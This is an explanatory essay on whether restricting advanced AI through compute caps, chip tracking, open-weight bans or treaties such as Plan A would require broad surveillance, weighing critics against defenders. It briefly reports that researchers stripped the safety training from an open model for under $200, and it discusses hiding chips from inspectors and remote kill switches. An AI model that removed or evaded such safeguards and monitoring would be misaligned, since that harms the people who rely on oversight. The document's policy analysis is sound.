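# Would restricting AI require broad surveillance?

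## What would be restricted, and who would be watched

Proposals to restrict advanced artificial intelligence range from limits on the computing power a company may use to bans on publishing finished models. These are capability restrictions, rules that limit how powerful an AI system anyone may train, release or use, or who may do so. Each needs some way to catch people who break it. Opponents often argue that this would amount to mass surveillance, and supporters answer that inspectors would visit factories and server halls and leave everyone else alone.

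In July 2026, the two sides argued over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China slow AI down together, and each knows where nearly all of the other's AI chips are. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every inmate. Scott Alexander, who had a small part in writing the plan, soon replied in an Astral Codex Ten blog post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He wrote that governments already register and inspect the makers of the sedative Xanax, and that "most people who weren't Xanax factories weren't affected in any way."

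### Training, running and releasing a model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. To train the model, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

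Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power per question than training it, but it happens every time someone uses the model. Newer models also work through intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems but uses more computing power per question. So a limit on training alone no longer covers everything that makes a system capable.

Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A common one, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000. People often measure computing power (compute) in H100-equivalents or in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

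*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why regulators favour hardware as a target. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a few firms control key steps in chipmaking, and sellers can refuse to supply chips. It is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms and trained models. The paper also acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running inside it. To learn that, regulators would have to get the owner to monitor and report how its computers are used, and privacy concerns begin with that monitoring.

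What happens after training matters as much. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights to themselves and let people send in questions over the internet, so the company can log the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as one-directional: a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. The developer also loses sight of it, and can neither notice abuse nor trace it to a source. (Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer, so this is hardly an outsider's complaint.)

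Safeguards on open models can also be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with under $200 of compute. Open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so a rule that covers only closed models would only briefly delay access to similar capabilities without safeguards.

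Open weights also help protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, and no AI company holds a log of its questions. Households can't do the same with the largest open models, which need far more hardware than a household owns. Still, a ban on new open models would push people towards services where the provider can keep records of their use.

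### The kinds of restriction

A cap on training compute forbids training a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would set such caps, track AI chips and check what the chips are doing. Checking of this kind, whether of states or companies, is called verification. Plan A instead limits capabilities, with a ceiling that the US and Chinese governments raise together over time.

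Regulators can also require approval before a finished model is released. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 list of options from a US government agency, includes official review before a developer publishes weights. It also includes staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns what goes wrong. The US government improvised something similar in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable. It let the model back on the market after the company promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

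Under vetted access, the developer may run the model only for people who pass a check. The rules can distinguish between asking the model questions, retraining it on new data and building it into a product. Vetted access is milder than a ban for most purposes, but it requires someone to know who the users are.

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would leave existing copies alone. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom but denies that it involves surveillance. It argues that most open models come from a few Chinese companies, which would stop making them, so nobody would need to search private computers. That seems right for models that cost $100 million to train, but it is less clear for small ones. NTIA notes that people make AI-generated sexual images of children with models far smaller than those its report focused on. Enforcing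 a ban on those small models would mean policing many more people. In 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Some people who sent the agency comments argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the US constitution.

The last kind of restriction limits research itself. The proposed treaty would outlaw work that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Plan A has regulators ban only the most dangerous lines of research. One reader of its launch post wanted to go much further, with restrictions on teaching and publishing about advanced learning algorithms and security clearances for researchers, citing American secrecy about radar as a precedent. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would probably damage public judgement about AI risks,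 but was open to the idea if someone could reduce the harm. Because a new algorithm can start on a whiteboard, enforcing a ban on it means paying attention to what people write and say to each other, rather than just counting chips.

### Four layers of monitoring

"Surveillance" covers too much here, so it helps to ask who or what somebody is watching.

Chip monitoring means tracking and inspecting AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that hold them. One example is location verification, or working out where a chip physically is. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports growing interest in it among US policymakers because smugglers keep evading Washington's 2022 export controls; by one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Monitoring would involve the staff of a few chip designers and factories, plus data-centre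 operators and their larger customers. Some thousands of them would probably have to deal with an inspector at some point.

Developer monitoring consists of the audits, reports and tests that a government requires of companies that build models. For example, an auditor might check whether a company follows its safety framework, the document explaining how it will manage the risks of stronger models. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. This suggests that developer monitoring would cover about a dozen companies building frontier models (the most capable at the time), and their employees.

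User monitoring would affect far more people. It includes checking the identities of people who use AI and storing, scanning or reporting what they type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Some of this monitoring already happens. OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account months before that person killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

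Population monitoring covers everyone in a country, including people who have never used a chatbot. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how US federal agencies can legally buy bulk commercial data and match it against anonymous social media accounts to find out who runs them. *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (The Intercept, 2026) covers the growing use of private surveillance contractors such as Flock, which sells cameras that read licence plates.

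People worry most about what can be called "broad monitoring", which means population monitoring, or user monitoring that covers most users. Checking the identity of everyone who opens a chatbot would count, but checking the passports of a few thousand biologists before they may use a specialised model would not.

Different restrictions target different layers. A compute cap starts with chips, and approval before release starts with developers. Vetted access covers users by design, and that coverage becomes broad if everyone wants the restricted model. A ban on open weights requires little more than pressure on developers, as long as only large companies can train the models in question. Research limits fit these layers least well because they require watching scientists, who may not work for an AI company or own AI chips.

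### Monitoring with and without a restriction

The relevant amount of monitoring is what would take place with the restriction minus what would take place over the same years without it. Some monitoring would happen either way, so a list of everything inspectors would do under the restriction would overstate its effect. Most of the disagreement over Plan A is about the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the policy.

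Know-your-customer rules require a seller to establish who its customers are, as banks must. The Trump administration imposed them on AI chipmakers in January 2026, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so a treaty with the same requirement would add no new surveillance there. A treaty could even reduce surveillance. Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, which means providers would commit not to store what users send or what the model answers. If providers kept that commitment, their users would be less exposed than ChatGPT's users were in 2026.

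A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the promise would cover only a small share of the world's AI computing and that governments could drop it while keeping the rest of the plan. One of the plan's authors responded that the prospects for surveillance were worse under the alternatives, such as an unrestrained race. Comparing the plan with its alternatives is at least the right approach. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of the responses, criticizes Ramez Naam, a writer who opposes the plan, for instead comparing it with a future in which AI races ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong.

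Comparing restrictions with existing surveillance can also make them look better than they are. The fact that companies already read some chats doesn't justify a rule under which governments read them too. A power that a government could use today is also different from one it uses every day. The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see what goes on in data centres if it wants to. One commenter replied that using the government's existing powers over AI companies takes a lot of political capital and may end in defeat in court. A standing inspection regime would largely remove these obstacles, which have some value as a limit on government surveillance.

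Adding the four layers into one total would also be a mistake. Almost nobody would say that ten more inspectors at a chip factory add as much surveillance as ten more people reading private conversations.

### Three claims that often run together

"Restricting AI means a surveillance state" can mean that a restriction needs broad monitoring because nothing less would catch violators. This claim is largely technical, and depends on how much hardware a forbidden model requires and what an inspector can learn from outside the machines. The Xanax comparison addresses this claim, and it works as long as dangerous models can come only from a few large, visible places.

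It can also mean that monitoring tends to grow, so a regime that begins with chip factories later extends beyond them. The evidence for this is historical. Alexander gives an example that supports the critics: the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. The government also controls Xanax, but enforcement of those rules has spread into ordinary life far less, so neither drug shows what regulation in general would do.

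The third meaning concerns abuse. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A gives the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control", and that its checks would detect a country breaking the deal but would not stop a government misusing it. His objection could hold even if the inspectors never left the data centres, because Plan A would eventually put software on AI chips that lets either Washington or Beijing halt them at any time. Halting chips involves no surveillance, but the ability to do it would give both governments power over every business that had come to depend on AI. Someone who accepts everything Alexander says about factory inspections could still reasonably object to that.

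## The view that restricting AI leads to broad surveillance

Critics who link AI restrictions to mass surveillance object to different restrictions. Some argue against a worldwide ban lasting decades, and others against licences for AI companies or a treaty with inspectors. Several would accept milder rules, including some that involve a fair amount of checking.

### A pause that lasts for decades

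Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a long enough pause on AI development would probably require a worldwide police state. The essay was part of a September 2023 debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The pause he had in mind was a legal restriction, with no fixed end date, that delays advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He defined advanced AI as systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such a restriction at between 10% and 50%.

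Barnett argues that governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens because a country gains so much by becoming one. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. So he thinks a lasting pause would need very strong global coordination, probably a world government, and that creating such a government might mean war with countries that refused to join.

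Governments would also have to restrain people inside their own countries. Training costs keep falling, and Barnett thought someone could eventually train a human-level AI for about $1 million at 2023 prices. Others could then copy it cheaply and perhaps run it at home. Better algorithms are even harder to stop because they come largely from small experiments and papers that researchers post online. To halt that work, a government would have to police what most people consider free speech. Barnett concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take "a global police state", though he called this uncertain.

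Barnett illustrates the surveillance he has in mind with a scene from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked how a society could contain a cheap technology capable of destroying civilisation. In the scene, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to a computer. When the computer flags something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send a drone or the police. Barnett adds that the damage from such surveillance could outlast the AI pause, pointing out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

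These arguments support the need for broad monitoring only if a restriction lasts. As long as training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, nobody has to watch home computers. Barnett says he is quite uncertain about the merits of a brief pause, and his main worry is that it would turn into a long one. In 2011 the German government planned a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. He expects the same with AI because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. A longer ban would require monitoring more people only if training became cheap in the meantime.

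Another of Barnett's examples suggests that a technology can be restricted without a police state. Americans may legally build nuclear power plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. Barnett offers this as a model of how an AI ban might come about without anyone declaring one. But reactors are too large and expensive for anyone to build at home, so the example is reassuring only about technologies that stay expensive.

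One commenter argued that even if a long pause would require totalitarianism, it doesn't follow that a pause would lead to it, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause if nothing milder could sustain it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown in size and scope for two centuries. Those facts show that authoritarian government is common, but not that a free country would adopt it to save an AI ban. A pause that collapsed after fifteen years because nobody would pay to enforce it would have added little surveillance. Barnett accepts that readers can take his argument as a reason to think a long pause is infeasible or as a measure of how bad it would be, and he thinks either reading counts against campaigning for one.

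He is sympathetic to some regulation, such as compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for releasing powerful systems. Both would mostly mean monitoring developers. He also agrees that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that it was.

Nora Belrose, who took part in the same debate, doubted that the world could agree on a global pause. She argued that if it could, the means of enforcing the pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considers itself an existential catastrophe. She left the details to Barnett's essay, so she adds agreement on this point but little new evidence.

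She says that if only some countries joined a pause, developers there could rent computers elsewhere and keep working from home. To stop them, a government would have to find out who was using foreign servers and for what, at least among people renting a lot of computing power. A worldwide treaty could address this at the foreign data centre instead. So a restriction that covers fewer countries may require watching more people.

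### Who keeps the full model

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, worries about who would still have full use of the best models if AI were restricted. He was responding to a white paper that proposed government safety standards for developing frontier models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

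Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A company can therefore guarantee safety only by keeping the public away from the model itself and offering a narrow service like ChatGPT instead. Its own staff keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders could. If people come to rely on that model for most of what they read and write, whoever controls it can also shape opinion and censor. He thinks licensing would make matters worse because an undemocratic board would decide who gets full access. Those left out would have a strong incentive to get the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft.

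Howard's argument so far is about abuse, mainly by companies, but he turns to surveillance when he asks how anyone would enforce the limits. Volunteers could pool their home computers over the internet to train a model, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@home. In 2023, he wrote, the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI. To prevent such pooling, governments would have to make every manufacturer of suitable chips build in monitoring. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert who had studied such mechanisms and wrote that policing people's personal computers "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that the rules wouldn't work without such policing.

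Whether Howard is right depends on how complete the enforcement has to be. A regulator would have to worry about every gaming PC to guarantee that nobody anywhere trains a dangerous model, but not to slow the leading companies by a few years. Howard says that organising volunteers on the scale required would be difficult. A project that had to recruit many thousands of strangers would also have trouble staying secret.

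He would rather regulate what people do with AI. His suggestions include rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, and a duty to disclose when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he admits would be a big job but much less invasive than restricting the world's computers. These rules would still require inspectors, who would visit laboratories and hospitals and have little reason to look at anyone's chats.

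A restriction could also reduce the inequality that concerns Howard. Plan A proposes limiting how far the models that companies use internally can get ahead of the ones they sell. The blogger 1a3orn, whose essay *AI 2040* criticizes most of the plan, singled out this proposal for praise. Howard's argument is strongest against rules that keep models from the public but let developers continue improving their own.

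### Uranium and AI chips

People who favour strict chip controls often point out that governments already control uranium without oppressing anyone. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay posted on the EA Forum, argues that the comparison fails. Its author is an expert on the computing used to train and run AI models, and played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls.

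Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. An inspector can therefore check that the uranium goes into power stations. The inspector doesn't need to monitor the countless uses of the electricity, such as running a fridge or printing pamphlets, because they have no bearing on whether someone is building a bomb.

AI chips are themselves general-purpose and can do a vast range of legitimate work. They have no equivalent of the power station, which turns a dangerous material into something harmless that anyone may have. Somebody therefore has to learn how a chip is being used to tell whether that use is permitted. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the excessively risky computations and leave nearly everyone else's private, and decided that there probably isn't one. Shavit had also hoped for such a method. The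 author concludes that controls as strict as some people propose would intrude on "all people and industries".

How much surveillance a restriction requires depends on the rule. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, inspectors would have to tell a huge training run from a data centre answering millions of questions, but they would not need to know what the questions were. Enforcing a law against using AI to design a pathogen would require a person or a program to look at the content of the work. The essay is therefore much more convincing about content rules than about limits on size.

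The argument also moves rather quickly from inspecting chips to watching everybody. Most people will never own an AI chip, and inspecting one threatens their privacy only if it handles their messages, medical questions or business plans. 1a3orn fills in this step. Plan A predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI, and it would let governments tap the data centres and read what passes through. "Physical access to all AI activity", as 1a3orn puts it, would then mean access to most of what people do. Limiting inspections to the machines therefore protects privacy less as more of daily life runs through them.

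The essay also argues that control over computing power could be abused. Whoever controlled the world's supply would hold great power, partly because the controls would be so severe and partly because everyone would need computing power. At a time when democracies are weakening, the essay argues, a leader could use that position to stay in office permanently, and the result might be worse than human extinction. People who say the only downside of slowing AI is a short delay leave out this risk.

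The author would still keep some controls, including certain export restrictions and know-your-customer rules for chips. The drawbacks and risks grow as controls become stricter, so the essay's argument is about how strict they should be. For example, a government can learn from an export licence who bought a shipment of 10,000 chips, but not what the buyer's customers are typing.

### Powers that a government could misuse

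Séb Krier's complaint that Plan A's checks would catch cheating countries but not abusive governments rests on a reading of history. He argues that the horrors of the past came more often from states than from commerce, so moving power from AI companies to governments only changes who holds the reins. The plan involves taps on data-centre networks and the possibility of shutting down 90% of training compute. Krier thinks a government could turn such powers against its own people. The plan has an appendix on preventing abuse, but he finds it unpersuasive. (As a Google DeepMind employee, he jokes that "of course" an "evil lab employee" would say such things.)

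According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ramez Naam thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the proposals are well meant but calls them "profoundly authoritarian", and says the twentieth century was full of well-meant authoritarianism. He does favour third-party audits of AI companies. He also says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could advance very suddenly, escape control and plausibly turn against people.

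The survey replies that democracies tolerated heavier restrictions during the Covid pandemic and both world wars, and that nobody sensible equates those with fascism or communism. This addresses the comparison to those regimes, but not Krier's concern about what a later, worse government could do with equipment that a well-meaning one had installed.

The AI Futures Project answered him more directly in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Besides its point that Washington can already look inside data centres, the group says the president can take control of a company through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and can use export controls to stop a company from releasing a model. The group argues that the taps spread power out, because they let the public and foreign governments see what Washington could see anyway. Everyone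 would be able to read the code that trains the leading models, which the group considers crucial for preventing an extreme concentration of power.

This is a good answer for training code but a weaker one for people's conversations with AI models. When a reader of 1a3orn's essay made the same point about those conversations, another reader disagreed. Under existing norms, the government can make a company hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. To get others, officials would have to lie to the company about their reasons. With a tap on the hardware, they would not need to ask the company, and they could also capture conversations it never recorded.

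In the comments under the reply to Krier, a co-author of Plan A conceded that the plan would make governments more involved in AI than they are now, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

How dangerous such powers are depends partly on how selectively a government can use them. In a comment reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that a pause button is much more useful for persecution if its owners can cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves than if it shuts down computing for everyone, including them. He thinks Plan A is closer to the all-or-nothing kind and gives it credit for that. But a government can use the taps selectively, reading one dissident's messages without exposing its own.

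The risk also grows with the time the taps stay in place, even if training never gets cheaper. If, for illustration, each four-year term brings a 5% chance of a government willing to misuse the taps, the risk is 5% for taps that last one term and about 23% for taps that last twenty years. A short restriction that leaves its taps in place permanently is therefore riskier than a longer one that removes them when it ends, so what happens to the taps afterwards matters more than when the treaty expires.

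### Safeguards that rulers could drop

1a3orn calls Plan A's rule on zero data retention "detachable", and the rule would fully cover very little of the plan's computing. By 1a3orn's account, the plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide run consumer AI with a full promise of zero data retention, and up to 100 billion, a million times as many, with no promise at all. Another tier of up to 100 million would carry a weaker, probabilistic promise. The plan has elaborate measures to keep the United States and China from leaving the chip agreement but nothing comparable to hold either of them to the privacy rule, which 1a3orn says rests on "a hope".

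A commenter turned this into a general argument. For any Plan X that deals with the dangers of AI while keeping power spread out, there is a Plan X* that is the same except that it drops the safeguards and gives power to the people carrying out the plan. Those people choose which version to adopt, and X* is better for them. The commenter asked why China would sign Plan A when it could have Plan A without the privacy rule.

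One of Plan A's authors replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments sharing control, some of them democracies, would be far better than a single dictator. The author added that governments could strip the safeguards from any other plan, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of zero-retention computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. If the plan works without its least private features, its supporters can drop them before anybody signs, which would leave rulers with fewer ready-made powers to take over.

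Another reader suggested that European governments and AI companies might defend the safeguards. The governments would want to use AI for state secrets without letting each other read them, so they might set up joint audits that could also protect private customers. The companies might compete on privacy if a treaty stopped them from competing on capability. 1a3orn doubted that governments would offer their most private services to foreigners, and expected more from small companies running open models on their own machines. Plan A would rule out much of that option by stopping new open-weight models.

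In its general form, the argument is too broad, because it would apply to any law that lets the police search a house with a warrant. Such a law could be changed to let them search without one, but many countries have kept the warrant requirement for generations because courts, voters and opposition parties make it hard to drop. So the argument works only where rulers would lose little by dropping a safeguard, and Plan A's privacy rule seems to be such a case. Washington has a strong interest in whether Beijing is hiding chips and would threaten a great deal to stop it, but it loses nothing if Beijing reads its own citizens' chats. The treaty partners would therefore police each other's chip limits and leave privacy to domestic politics, which protects it much less in China than in a country with independent courts. The commenter was pessimistic even about American voters.

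If the commenter is right, a government could expand monitoring without hiring any new inspectors, just by canceling a promise about data it could already reach. That would also make abuse easier. But the argument also has an implication that most opponents of restriction won't like. The commenter thought only Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, might escape it, presumably because there would be less power for anyone to seize. Barnett argues that this kind of ban ends up needing the most police. Someone who accepts both arguments would have to think that a total shutdown starts out as the option least open to abuse by rulers and becomes more dangerous every year it continues.

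## The view that AI chips can be regulated like other industrial goods

Scott Alexander thinks AI chips can be regulated like other industrial goods, because a few large factories make them, mostly for other large companies, and governments already know how to inspect factories. In Astral Codex Ten, he retells a story about a Washington insider who found it maddening to discuss regulation with people in Silicon Valley. When the insider proposed what he thought were the obvious rules, they would reply that only a world dictatorship could enforce them, and he would have to point out that the government had regulated eggs, or possibly milk, that way for fifty years. Alexander also complains that people who predict dystopia never try to measure how bad the proposed rules would be.

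### What Plan A would require

Six people wrote *AI 2040*, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Its launch post calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast episode with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the story, a US president offers China a deal in the late 2020s, after several alarming AI models. China accepts partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

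The two governments would start with the supply of new chips. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both would tell chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories that supply them, to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Buyers such as Google would have to register, accept inspections, and get permission to resell a chip.

Existing chips are a little harder to control. Most sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help investigators find others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of them this way. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side could send auditors and install equipment to monitor how the other's chips were used. That equipment would take another year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch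 would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

If China had ten million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would let it hide 150,000 of them, enough for a training run on today's scale. Plan A assumes that each side will try to hide chips. It considers a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station, and works out how much power the site would need and how smuggled chips would get there. It estimates that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Because of that estimate, Plan A can leave small owners alone. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so nobody has to track down laptops or "miscellaneous startups with their little server".

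He adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big data centres to reach it within months without a deal. This is a fair point about the danger of having none, but it doesn't make a deal easier to enforce. If hidden clusters turned out to be more dangerous than the authors expect, governments would want to search harder for them.

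Under Plan A, companies would publish the logs of their training data centres as the work happened, including the designs of their models and the methods they used to give the models values. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers publication to relying on government auditors, because an auditor who visits once a month leaves the company a month to misbehave. Auditors may also mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research, whereas rival companies would have the expertise and motive to spot it. This monitoring would demand a lot of developers, but it would give a government little information that its citizens lack.

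Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan creates no world regulator. If the deal collapsed, each government could disable the other's newer chips with a kill switch, or seize them if the data centres were in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so each could seize the other's machines without firing missiles at the other's cities.

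One part of the plan covers much more than chips. During the 2030s of the scenario, AI systems make the economy grow so fast that governments fear another arms race and new weapons, including engineered diseases. They therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which *Introducing Plan A* describes as "heavily monitored by all parties". People working in those zones would probably face far more scrutiny than the staff of a chip factory do now. (By 2036, though, the scenario has only 8% of Americans in paid work, so most people might rarely go near one.)

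### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander separates two ways a regulation can do harm. It can deprive people of something they want, or its enforcement can expand government power and push people into dangerous ways of evading the rules. He assumes that people who warn of a surveillance state mean the harm from enforcement. To judge that risk, he looks at how the United States controls Xanax and stimulants like Adderall. Both factories and pharmacies face inspections, and pharmacies must show that their stock is secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of forms and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think any of this has turned the United States into a surveillance state.

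Alexander informally guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying regulation makes it to work in them. His own figures were the 40th and 75th percentiles, a chip expert's were the 20th and 95th, and those from the AI model Claude Fable were the 60th and 97th. These figures differ widely on how regulated the industry is today, but they all show a large jump. Alexander also guesses that chips would cost a few percent more. That would hardly matter to buyers, since the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by about 30% a year.

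But a ranking like this measures the burden on an industry, not how many people outside it are watched. Alexander himself says that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. Banking rules create a lot of work for banks, and they also put most people's purchases on record. A chip industry at the 95th percentile might leave the public alone or might resemble banking, depending on whether the duties stop with the companies that own the chips or extend to everyone who uses their services.

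Medicines have the same problem. When an American pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it enters the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. So Alexander's claim that the rules didn't affect most people outside the factories is true only because most people don't take these drugs. Plan A has no such register of AI users, so it intrudes on them less than the rules for Xanax do, but his example is still a product that is tracked all the way to the customer. The uranium objection also applies, since pills, unlike AI chips, don't process private messages.

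The comparison works better as an answer to people who think chip rules can't be enforced without a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so they would be easier to inspect. The government could use much the same methods it already uses on other manufacturers.

Alexander concedes that the chip rules would reduce people's freedom in three ways. The chip industry would face much stricter regulation, governments might briefly tax phones and computers to hold down demand, and companies would have to stop training new open-weight models. He calls these burdens "substantial" but says none of them involves a surveillance state. His list covers only the chip rules, so it leaves out the monitored economic zones. It also leaves out the power to halt chips remotely, which he describes earlier in the essay and which is closer to Séb Krier's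 concern.

### Laptops and phones

Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a cheaper device almost certainly doesn't contain one. Combining hundreds of ordinary chips is a poor substitute because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to each other. The largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips.

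Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or 400 to 800 million devices if people own about eight billion. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not secretly. This is a good answer to Jeremy Howard's worry that volunteers could pool their gaming computers, at least for models as large as today's best.

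The answer could change if people owned many more devices. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s, and an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner. Plan A suggests that if a doubling seemed likely, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total production and letting companies trade permits. People would pay more for a laptop but wouldn't need permission to own it. Governments could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, which Alexander thinks is more likely. The redesigned chips would need no tax or limit.

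Redesigned chips would restrict what people can do with their own machines. A student might be unable to train a small, harmless model to recognise birdsong. How much people would lose depends on the design, which Alexander doesn't specify. Training a model and running one use largely the same arithmetic, so a chip designed to do that arithmetic poorly would also run private chatbots poorly, and perhaps games. But a chip limited only in how quickly it could exchange data with thousands of others would leave nearly all home uses unaffected.

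Neither design requires surveillance. A government that trusts the chip has less reason to find out what its owner is doing. But some owners would try to restore the missing functions. The government could safely ignore a hobbyist who altered one machine, since one machine can't train a frontier model, and pursue only people who altered thousands. If it tried to catch every hobbyist, it would need to inspect private computers.

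### A treaty with much lower limits

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would go much further than Plan A. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely.

The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that. The draft would limit additional training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Developers could do training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they reported them beforehand and let an international agency monitor them. They would not have to report smaller runs.

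The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $640,000. At typical efficiency, they would take about two and a half weeks to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner just below the limit couldn't realistically train a forbidden model. Large data centres could keep running existing models, but inspectors would check that they weren't training new ones. Ordinary people would keep their home computers and today's chatbots, but wouldn't get the better chatbots that Plan A would allow.

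The line between a home computer and an AI chip is less clear than Alexander suggests. Nvidia sells desktop processors for AI work that come within about a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip largely to a technical body, which might well decide that these processors count. Someone with one such processor would still be far below the limit, but a university laboratory that linked fifty together would probably have to deal with inspectors.

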